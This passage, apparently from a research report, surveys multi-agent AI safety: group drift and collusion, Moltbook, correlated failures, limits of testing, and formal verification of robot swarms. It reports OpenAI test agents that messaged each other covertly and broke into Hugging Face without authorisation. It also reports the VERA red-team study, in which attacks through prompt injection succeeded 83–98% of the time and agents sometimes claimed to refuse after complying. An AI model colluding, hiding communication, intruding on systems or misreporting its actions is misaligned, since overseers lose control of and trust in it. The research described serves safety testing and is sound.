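Even small groups can shift an agent's judgement. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas about directly harming one person to help many. All six judged the harm more acceptable after discussing it in groups of two or three than when reasoning alone.

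Mistakes can also spread between agents that are trying to help each other. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026) observed the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents work together for eight hours a day. The agents repeatedly shorten their memories to save space, which can preserve a firm conclusion but drop the doubts that came with it. Kozobarich warns that other agents can then record an invented detail as fact and base decisions on it.

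A few agents with a different aim can start a conflict. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a game with groups of agents, usually 24 to a group. Two agents met at random and each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and did not know it belonged to a group. Even so, whole groups settled on one letter, including groups of 200.

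The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The size of the determined minority a group can resist on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

Groups in this game also developed preferences that their members lacked. When choosing between Q and M, new agents of one model picked M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from chance. By the third meeting, they picked it 56.3% of the time. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure. After two failures in a row, however, they favored M. Agents that had tried M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated meetings turned this imbalance into a strong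 group preference for M.

Group size can also change the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models responded to every possible memory in a similar game, then used these records to simulate far larger groups. Outcomes became more predictable as groups grew, until every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. This took two agents for some models and word pairs, and about 10,000 for others. Some preferences also reversed. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test of five agents would have given the wrong prediction for six. Word games are far simpler than real work, but they show that results from a small group may not hold for a large one.

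Hammond and colleagues cite pricing software at German petrol stations as an example of collusion. The OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are another example, since nobody had authorised them to work together. Collusion is hard to prevent because it uses abilities that developers want, such as dividing up work and sharing results.

### What happened on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents could post, opened on 28 January 2026. It seemed to offer a chance to watch a large group of agents outside the laboratory. Within days, its agents appeared to found a religion, debate their own consciousness and publish manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) asked how much of this behaviour came from people.

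There was good reason to ask whether people were directing the agents. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that a flaw let people post as any agent. Li looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so steady posting suggests that an agent is running on its own, while irregular posting suggests that someone is prompting it.

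Li measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the site's most famous episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts had written 32% of all comments.

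Li used a 44-hour shutdown to check the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the method, but timing is indirect evidence. An agent may post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing, and a person can schedule posts at regular times. Li's other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, did not match the timing. The shutdown can also distort the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, but one 44-hour gap among 20 normal ones would raise its score to about 1.4 unless the analyst excludes it.

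Even an agent that posts without prompting reflects its owner's choices. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners give their agents more freedom than others do.

DARPA's briefing on DICE cites Moltbook to support its claim that an isolated group of agents will drift from its purpose. The same page includes Li's estimate that people influenced more than half of the accounts, so the group was hardly isolated, and Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone. Much of the agents' activity was also shallow, with 93.8% of comments replying directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation. Moltbook is better evidence that investigators need reliable records of which actions came from agents and which from people.

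### Can structure and variety make a group safer?

Supporters of groups can reply that many of these failures come from poor organisation. A well-designed group, with separate roles, models that make different mistakes, and a leader to compare answers, might catch errors that one agent would miss.

There is good evidence for part of the explanation. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced faulty agents into groups. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in groups with a leader, 10.5 points in groups of equals and 23.7 points in chains where each agent passed its work to the next. The leaders saw several answers to the same question, which made a bad answer easier to spot.

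However, Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents and found that structure had little effect on the ethics gap. The two results are compatible because a leader can notice an odd answer among three answers to the same question, but has nothing to compare when the agents submit a cost estimate, a market study and a draft. Kim, Gu and colleagues also measured less error amplification under an orchestrator, as described earlier, but error amplification had no detectable relationship with success in their statistical model.

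Using varied agents has also had mixed results. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that groups with different models and assigned personas usually beat equally large groups of identical agents, and could match or beat them with one-eighth as many agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which taking the majority result of three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But it also cites research in which mixing models brought less than half the improvement expected if the models' errors were independent.

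*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), however, reports that models from different families still shared blind spots when they worked in mixed groups to write code, assess job applicants or review papers. Both findings can be true, because a mixed group can make fewer mistakes on average while its members still miss the same rare case, which may matter more for safety.

The models may also rely on the same faulty information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that agents on different models can all fail if they use the same search index or sensor readings. If every delivery robot uses the same map and a staircase is missing from it, adding a second model will not reveal the staircase. Software engineers found a similar problem decades ago, when programs written by separate teams for the same task often failed on the same difficult inputs.

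Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions and a reviewer catches 90% of mistakes. If their errors are independent, the final error rate is 0.1%. If the reviewer shares the misconception behind half of the mistakes, it catches none of those and 90% of the rest, and the final rate is 0.55%. The reviewer still nearly halves the error rate, so it may well be worth using, but an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the final rate by a factor of more than five.

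A group therefore works best when ordinary code enforces the rules and someone compares several answers to the same question, each based on different evidence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how different the models are. The delivery company would do better to test both models on the same icy kerbs and blocked ramps, count how often they make the same mistake, and repeat the comparison whenever either model changes.

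## Why is testing not enough?

Testing means running a system and checking what it does. One failed test can prove that a system breaks its rules, but showing that it will almost never break them takes far more tests. The number soon becomes impractical for a large group of agents.

### Too many situations to try

Suppose each delivery robot is always in one of ten situations, such as loading, crossing a road or waiting for a charger. A tester could put one robot through all ten in an afternoon. But each additional robot multiplies the number of joint situations by ten, so the whole group has the 10 to the power of 1,000 mentioned earlier. A simulator that had checked a billion joint situations every second since the universe began would have covered fewer than 10 to the power of 27.

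Many of these situations are equivalent. If the robots are interchangeable, a tester needs to know only how many are in each state, not which ones. This cuts the total to about 3 × 10^21 situations, which would still take the same simulator about 90,000 years. The shortcut also stops working once robots have their own memories and no longer behave alike. Mathematical methods can shrink the state space much further, but testers who only run the system can check just a sample of it.

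### The rule of three

A simple formula gives the size of sample that testers need. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers want this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a system this bad would very probably have failed at least once:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

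The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in *N* runs therefore takes about 3*N* runs without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one run fails, the test needs about 4.7*N* runs in total.

The table applies the rule to the delivery company, whose 1,000 robots each work ten hours a day, for a total of 10,000 robot-hours a day.

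| What the company wants to show | Evidence needed, with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A robot gets stuck less than once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 robot-hours | 3 hours |
| A robot has an accident less than once in a million hours | 3 million robot-hours | 300 days |
| A robot kills someone less than once in 100 million hours | 300 million robot-hours | 82 years |
| The whole group jams on fewer than one day in 1,000 | 3,000 days | 8 years |

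Using more robots speeds up the first three tests but not the last. A thousand robots provide 10,000 hours of evidence a day about individual robots, but only one day of evidence about how the group behaves. The company could run a second group in another city, but it would need many such groups to shorten the test much. Failures that occur only in groups therefore take the longest to test for.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

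In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

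Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate can take too long to be practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But shared mistakes might make them fail together once in 10 million hours, and a 100-year test would probably not reveal this. The same problem arises when agents check each other's work. A test long enough to measure how often each agent makes a mistake may be far too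 short to measure how often two agents make the same rare one.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make few decisions and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system received one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same standard would take about 16 months. This could help with a software agent that makes one important decision a day, if the simulated decisions resemble the real ones.

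*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Traffic accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Real cars will not have a perfect record, and measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

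Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, but it still has too few miles to report deaths separately. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to meet the 95% standard.

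Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. The IIHS, the American car insurers' research institute, studied 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

We can learn little from these figures about how the cars behave as a group. Koopman, the computer engineer who commented on the San Francisco power cut, warns in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety figures can understate unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams. Hundreds of cars could block a city without injuring anyone, and the injury rate per mile would not change.

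The rule of three also assumes that testers know nothing about the system beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem objected that nobody develops a car without taking many precautions. They consider it more realistic to calculate how much safe driving adds to the confidence people already have.

Suppose the delivery company's engineers have studied the brakes and software and are 90% sure that the robots have one accident in a million hours, with a 10% chance that the rate is ten times higher. After 300,000 hours without an accident, which takes 30 days, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 99.3%. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 94%. Earlier analysis can therefore save much testing, but only if the engineers' confidence in it is justified. Confidence is hardest to justify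 for emergent behaviour, since studying each robot's design may not reveal it.

### Why a test of 50 agents may say little about 5,000

Testing is not enough partly because a small test group can miss problems that a large group will often face. If something unusual happens to one agent in 5,000 each day, testers with 50 agents will see it about once in 100 days, while a group of 5,000 will have to cope with it about once a day. The number of possible pairs also grows from 1,225 among 50 agents to about 12.5 million among 5,000, so 100 times as many agents gives about 10,000 times as many pairs that could get in each other's way.

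A group can also change its behaviour abruptly at a certain size. In the word game described earlier, one model's agents reversed their preference once a group had six members. Groups of Llama agents normally agreed on a word, but Flint and colleagues also found that large groups could fail to agree on two of the word pairs.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers an explanation for such a limit, using a formula from De Marzo, Castellano and García. Suppose each agent holds one of two opinions, and *m* is the majority's lead, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. An agent that sees the others' opinions adopts the majority's with probability ½ × (tanh(β*m*) + 1), where β measures how strongly the majority attracts it. After every agent has updated, the expected lead is tanh(β*m*), or roughly β*m* when the lead is small. If β is greater than 1, a small lead grows and the group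 comes to agree, but if β is less than 1, the lead shrinks and the group stays split.

In a larger group, each agent has more opinions to read and may find it harder to notice a narrow majority, so β can fall. The group stops reaching agreement once β drops below 1. If this happens at 1,000 agents, a group of 50 could agree in every test while a group of 5,000 identical agents never does.

Testing single agents more precisely does not necessarily solve the problem. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured how agents built on language models change their confidence in a claim after hearing from others. A standard model, in which agents average their neighbours' views, predicted one step reasonably well but gave the wrong final opinion for the group. Small errors can compound, so that a forecast that is 1% too low at every step is 63% too low after 100 steps. In simulations with up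 to 10,000 agents, groups based on four of the eight language models confidently adopted false claims, and how well the agents were connected did not explain the result.

These experiments are about words and opinions, so they cannot show how often a delivery fleet or a team of programmers would behave differently at a larger size. The company could test simulated groups of 50, 500 and 5,000 robots and look for a trend. A steady trend would be reassuring, but it could not rule out a sudden change just above 5,000.

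### Tests that nobody can repeat

Engineers usually confirm a result by repeating the test. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by staff of the US National Security Agency, argues that this is "no longer a viable testing paradigm" for large groups of agents. Shadows, leaves and weather change what each robot's sensors pick up. Radio delays change the order messages arrive in, and one late message can change what several robots do next. The paper proposes that agents keep a shared record of messages, positions and internal states, so engineers can at least work out afterwards what happened.

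It is hard to tell whether a repair has worked if a test run cannot be repeated exactly. Suppose two groups of robots block each other at a junction in 10% of test runs. An engineer changes the software and sees ten runs without a blockage. Ten clean runs would occur 35% of the time even if the change had done nothing. The engineer needs about 30 clean runs to be 95% confident that the blockage has become rarer (the rule of three). A simulator can repeat a run exactly if it controls every random choice and every delay. This is very useful for finding the cause of a failure, but the repaired software still has to work when the timing is different.

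Test results also go out of date. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a review for the US Department of Defense, points out that testers have traditionally judged a system as it is today. For a system that learns in use, they must also predict its behaviour "as it might become".

Frequent updates limit how much testing can show about each version of the software. If the delivery company updates its software every 30 days, each version completes 300,000 robot-hours. Even if there are no accidents in that time, the rule of three supports only the claim that accidents are rarer than one in 100,000 hours, and the company's target is one in a million. To claim more, the company has to argue that evidence about the old version still applies to the new one, or find a quicker way to test again after each change.

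Updates can also create groups that nobody has tested. If the company installs new software on 100 robots a night, old and new versions will work side by side for over a week. Each version may be safe in a group of its own kind, but the two could still differ on which robot gives way in a narrow passage. The surroundings can change too, and test results from the summer may not apply once the pavements are icy.

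### What does "correct" mean for a group?

Engineers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can test a group of agents. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) note that engineers can specify single robots in the usual way, but a swarm's performance depends on its emergent behaviour. They call for specifications of the whole swarm, which engineers could use to design, verify and monitor it.

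Setting a target for average performance is rarely enough. Suppose the delivery company requires its robots to deliver 99.9% of parcels on time. If they carry 100,000 parcels a week, 100 may be late, and all 100 could be for the same steep street. The group would meet its target even if that street got no parcels on time. The company could add a minimum for every street, but robots might then neglect urgent parcels elsewhere to meet it.

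*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* gives another example of competing demands. A driverless car reaches a market square where a crowd is wandering across the road. It is safest for the car to wait until the road clears, but that may take all day. Creeping forward makes progress but puts some pressure on the crowd. The number of vehicles matters too, since one delivery robot creeping through the square is a nuisance, while 30 could hem people in. A good specification for a group might therefore include a rule that a single robot wouldn't need, such as a limit on how many robots can enter the square at once.

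Engineers also tend to leave out of specifications what they take for granted. Suppose they use a program to design a controller for a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. The program may report that no such controller can exist, because the specification does not rule out moving walls, which could hit the robot. The engineers only have to add that walls do not move. For a group of robots, the engineers also have to state what each robot may assume about the others, and those assumptions can become false when the others adapt.

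Public attitudes can change what people need from the robots, even if the robots work exactly as before. If pedestrians become afraid, for example, the company may have to make the robots pass them at a greater distance, although no robot has ever hit anyone.

### Four ways of checking one swarm

Good testing can still find serious faults, especially when engineers check the same rule in several ways. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, did this with robots for a public cloakroom. Five robots searched an area 3.7 metres square for three carriers, which are platforms that hold people's belongings. A robot that found one lifted it from below and wandered until it reached the delivery area.

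The swarm had to obey three rules. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone around the fire exit, and no more than one was allowed in the amber zone around that. Fewer than 10% of the robots were allowed to stand still for over ten seconds outside the delivery area. The last rule shows that a specification for a group can change in meaning as the group grows. It allows none of five robots to stand still that long, but it allows 99 of 1,000 to do so, even if all 99 are in the same doorway.

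The researchers checked the swarm in four ways:

1. They ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each in a simple simulation. It assumed that robots recognised every object correctly, and it removed carriers as soon as they were delivered.
2. They ran ten trials in a more detailed simulation, which included friction, collisions and sensor noise. It used the same code as the real robots and left delivered carriers on the floor.
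3. They built formal models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions of the swarm. Each robot could be searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding an obstacle during one of these tasks. The models counted the robots in each state instead of following them individually, and took their probabilities from the simulations. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path through a model, then tested about 55 properties, such as the chance that a robot enters the red zone within a given time.
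4. They ran five trials with real robots and tracked them with a separate system of cameras, so that errors in the robots' own sensors could not affect the results.

All four methods showed robots breaking the fire-exit rule. The model checker also produced a counterexample, a sequence of events in which a robot entered the red zone after about 11 seconds. Because all four methods agree, the fault is unlikely to come from a mistake in one simulator, which gives the developers good reason to pay for a redesign.

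The methods gave different estimates of how bad the problem was. In the formal model based on the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone in 14 of 200 one-second steps, compared with 46 in the model based on the detailed simulation. The table compares the detailed simulation with the real robots.

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
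| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simulation correctly predicted the kind of failure but underestimated its extent, by a factor of four for crowding in the amber zone. This did not change the test result for a rule that forbids robots from ever entering the red zone. But if the rule had allowed a robot to be there for up to 60 seconds, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in reality.

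The researchers attribute the differences to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that build up during a trial. They could not run enough real trials to separate these causes. The real measurements also had gaps because the cameras could lose a robot when it was under a carrier, once for almost 23 seconds.

The work revealed two faults the team had not set out to find. In the simple simulation, robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their jobs. This could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress. The verification engineers also noticed that the first version of the simulation had no state for dropping off a carrier, so a robot went straight from picking one up to searching again. The designers then added the missing state.

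The four checks were not fully independent, because the formal models took their probabilities from the simulations and so could repeat any mistakes in them. The trials with real robots are therefore the best check on the rest, but they covered only the fire-exit rule. The swarm was also very small for a cloakroom meant to serve events with up to 10,000 people. The researchers proposed repairs, such as a radio beacon that would keep robots away from the exit, but had not yet tested them.

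### Automated tests for language-model agents

Agents built on language models are cheaper to test than robots. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated almost the whole process with a three-stage system called VERA.

In the first stage, a language-model agent went through about 800 research papers and sorted what it found into 124 risks (such as leaking passwords), 77 methods of attack and 30 kinds of software environment (such as email). It added a new category only if at least five papers or attack scenarios supported it.

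The second stage turns these lists into tests. There are 286,440 ways to combine a risk, an attack and an environment. VERA sampled ten environments for each pair of risk and attack, then removed impossible and duplicate combinations, which left 39,078 candidates. From these it produced 1,600 test cases. Each case has a specific violation, a prepared starting point (such as a mailbox containing a password) and a short program that checks whether the violation happened.

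In the third stage, VERA runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated set of programs with its own email, payments, messaging, code storage and web search. A second agent plays a hostile user for up to ten turns and changes its approach if the first agent refuses. In some runs, the second agent can also plant instructions in the first agent's tool results. The checking program looks first at what changed in the sandbox, because an agent may claim to have refused a request after carrying it out.

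The researchers tested four popular agent programs with several language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how often the agents completed ordinary tasks when not under attack.

| Agent program | Attack through messages only | Attack through messages and tools | Ordinary task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.2% | 93.1% | 80.1% |
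| Codex | 91.1% | 95.8% | 69.1% |
| Hermes | 93.4% | 97.8% | 74.8% |
| OpenClaw | 82.8% | 89.1% | 58.0% |
| Average | 90.6% | 93.9% | 70.5% |

These results show that a persistent attacker could make all four programs do serious harm. VERA searches for failures instead of sampling normal use, so the results do not mean that agents cause harm in 90% of ordinary sessions. The models are also older than the best ones now available. OpenClaw's lower figures partly reflect technical breakdowns during the tests, so they are weak evidence that it is safer. VERA may also miss some violations because it does not run the checking program when the attacking agent reports that it failed.

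A good score can also depend heavily on the choice of test. In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues used VERA's data to train a guard model, a program that judges whether an agent's behaviour is unsafe. Its accuracy on VERA's cases rose from 67% to 93%. On R-Judge, a separate set of tests, its accuracy was only 61.7%, compared with 59.4% for the same kind of guard without the training.

VERA tests one agent per sandbox, and the only other agent there is the attacker. So it cannot reveal failures that need several agents under test, such as when the OpenAI test agents found a way to message each other before they broke into Hugging Face. Testers could put several agents in one sandbox, but they would soon face the first counting problem again. If each of two agents could be in any of VERA's 39,078 candidate situations, there would be about 1.5 billion combinations to choose from.

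## Can safety be proved for any number of agents?

Engineers can prove some safety properties for groups of any size, but mostly when the agents are simple, follow known rules and are nearly all alike. Such a proof covers every situation the group could face, including those testers would never encounter. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) consider testing and simulation alone insufficient to certify autonomous robots, and they survey mathematical methods that could supplement them. These methods apply to a model of the robots, so a proof holds for real robots only as far as they behave like the model.

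### Two robots and one doorway

Model checking is an automatic search through every state a model can reach. Suppose two delivery robots share a doorway that fits only one, so they must never be inside it together. Each robot is waiting, cleared to go (it has looked and seen an empty doorway) or inside, so the pair has nine joint states. The model checker starts with both robots waiting, works out every state that one move could lead to, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more.

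Here it finds the forbidden state after four moves. Robot 1 sees an empty doorway, robot 2 sees the same, robot 1 drives in, and robot 2 drives in after it. Both robots followed their instruction to look first. Testers could easily miss this failure because it happens only when both robots look at nearly the same moment.

The fix is to have each robot look at the doorway and reserve it in a single step, so that no robot can be cleared while another is cleared or inside. The checker now finds only five reachable states, and none has both robots inside, which proves this model safe.

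Engineers can also ask whether something good eventually happens. In the repaired model, robot 2 might wait for ever, because robot 1 could keep leaving the doorway and reserving it again. In *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave an algorithm for checking both kinds of property and showed how to make it ignore unfair runs like this one.

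The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but a model of 20 robots already has about 3.5 billion joint states.

### Counting robots instead of naming them

Counting how many identical robots are in each state, instead of tracking each robot, is called a counting abstraction. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) describes groups this way. For 1,000 robots with three states each, counting reduces about 10^477 joint states to 501,501, which an ordinary computer can search. With ten states each, about 3 × 10^21 cases remain, far too many to list.

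A coarser description leaves out the numbers. If 412 robots are waiting, the checker records only that some are. Ten states then give 1,023 possible descriptions, whether there are 20 robots or 20 million, because each state is either occupied or empty and at least one is occupied.

The drawback is that the checker can raise false alarms. When one robot stops waiting, the checker cannot determine whether any others are still waiting, so it has to check both possibilities. It may then report a collision that could happen only with an endless supply of robots.

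### Why no method works for every group

Parameterised verification means proving a property for every group size at once. Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every such question correctly.

*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof that uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. In a row of robots that can each message the robots on their left and right, each robot can stand in for one square of the tape. It stores the symbol on that square, whether the machine is there and, if so, which step of its program it has reached.

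If the program finishes, it has used a finite number of squares, so a row with that many robots reaches the state "finished". If the program never finishes, no row of any length reaches that state. A method that could always determine whether some row reaches a given state could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The argument depends on the robots knowing their place in the row. If the agents are anonymous and each has a finite number of states, the question becomes decidable for several common ways of communicating. For agents that broadcast to the whole group, Esparza describes an algorithm that starts from the unsafe configurations and works backwards.

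Suppose the robots at the doorway use radio. A waiting robot broadcasts "mine" and enters, and every other waiting robot goes on standby. When the robot leaves, it broadcasts "free", and it and all the robots on standby go back to waiting. The system is unsafe if two or more robots are inside at once.

1. One step before the danger, either two robots were already inside, or one was inside and another was still waiting and then entered.
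2. The checker then looks for steps that lead to one robot inside and another waiting. "Mine" cannot do this, because it leaves nobody waiting. "Free" can do it only if a second robot was inside when the first one left.
3. Two robots inside is the original danger, so the search has found nothing new and stops.

At the start, every robot is waiting outside. That situation is not among those that lead to danger, so two robots can never be inside together, however many robots are in the group.

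This search always ends because a dangerous situation stays dangerous when more robots join, so a short list of the smallest dangerous situations can represent all the larger ones. But when agents communicate by broadcast, the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If agents instead share a memory that only one can lock at a time, the space needed can still grow exponentially with the size of one agent's program. Esparza reports that researchers have nevertheless verified many multithreaded programs, in which any number of copies of the same code run at once.

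The doorway proof also assumes that every robot hears every message. A robot in a radio dead spot would miss another robot's "mine" message, so it would still be waiting and could drive in.

Whether safety can be proved also depends on how the agents are connected. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) studies agents arranged in a tree, as when an orchestrator directs other orchestrators that each direct a few workers. If the depth of the tree or the number of phases in a run is limited, a program can determine whether the system is safe, but the worst case again requires a very large amount of computation.

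### A swarm that can fail at every size above two

For some groups of agents, checking a few small sizes settles whether all larger ones are safe. The size at which this becomes possible is called a cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found cutoffs for one restricted class of agents. They later extended the approach to robot swarms.

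*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) uses the example of the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. A robot counts as connected when enough others are within radio range, and it drives forward while connected. If it loses its connection, it turns round and drives back. Once connected again, it makes a random 90-degree turn and carries on. The researchers modelled the robots on a five-by-five grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that leaves on the east side reappears on the west. They wanted to know whether each robot always regains its connection, however often it loses it.

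The method has three steps:

1. It keeps one robot in full detail and replaces all the others with a record of which states are occupied. If the property holds in this abstract model, it holds for every size and the work is done. Here it failed, which proved nothing, because the failure might have been a false alarm.
2. It looks for a cutoff by comparing real swarms of increasing size with abstract ones. A size is a cutoff if a swarm that large can do everything that matters in the abstract model, and if extra robots can never block the steps that all robots take together. The tool found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes.
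3. It checks each size up to the cutoff. The property held for two robots but failed for one and for three. It therefore fails for every swarm of three or more.

The failure starts with three robots in the same square. Two go east and stay connected, while the third goes west, loses contact and turns round. It then follows the pair east at the same speed, so it never catches up.

This proof settles what happens with 5,000 robots, which neither a test of 50 nor ordinary model checking could have done. The model checker took 197 seconds for five robots, storing their 2.76 × 10^34 states in compressed form instead of listing them, and ran out of time with seven.

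The result is narrow, though, because a swarm fails if it breaks the property in even one possible run. A swarm of 40 could fail and still stay together almost every time. Real robots also never drive at exactly the same speed, so the third robot might eventually drift back into range.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also require the robots to be identical and relatively simple, and their surroundings to be finite. Some swarms have no cutoff, and for these the search may never end. The model leaves out collision avoidance, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio accept that their conditions cover only a small fraction of possible swarms.

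A related method always gives an answer, because it looks for a threshold for one property instead of a cutoff for all of them. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio build an abstract model, then cut off paths that repeat the same loop too often. They calculate the threshold by counting how many robots it would take to produce each remaining behaviour. From that threshold up, the property either holds for every swarm size or fails for every size, and one more check shows which. For the Beta algorithm, another method of gathering robots, they found a threshold of 16 and concluded that no swarm of 16 or more is certain to form a lasting cluster.

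They had not yet built this method into a tool, and the final check may be the hard part. Their model checker ran out of time on the alpha algorithm with seven robots, so a threshold of 16 may be correct but of little practical use.

Other researchers have relaxed different restrictions. *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems*, by Emerson and Namjoshi, allows one member to differ from the rest, such as a dispatcher with any number of identical robots that all move in step. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses automated logic solvers to check that no group, however large, can reach an unsafe state. Its example is a defender's robot cannon facing an unknown number of attacking robots.

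### How likely is a failure?

The alpha algorithm failed because a bad run was possible, but an engineer may care more about how often bad runs would happen. Probabilistic model checking assigns each move a probability and calculates the chance of reaching a bad state.

Suppose the doorway's radio protocol fails on one entry in 100,000 because a robot misses a message, and robots enter 2,000 times a day. The chance of two robots meeting inside is then about 2% on any one day and above 99% over a year. The arithmetic is exact, but the result depends on the engineers' estimate of lost messages. If messages go missing ten times as often as they estimated, the daily chance rises to 18%.

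Abeywickrama and colleagues used this method in the cloakroom study described earlier. If *Pa* is the chance of meeting an obstacle and *Ps* is the chance of finding a carrier, a searching robot starts to pick up a carrier with probability (1 − *Pa*) × *Ps* and keeps searching with probability (1 − *Pa*) × (1 − *Ps*).

They averaged these probabilities over all the simulated trials and sorted them into five levels to keep the model small enough to check. But averaging can hide the trials that matter most. If robots block the fire exit in one trial out of ten, for example, the averaged model may show mild crowding all the time and never a blocked exit.

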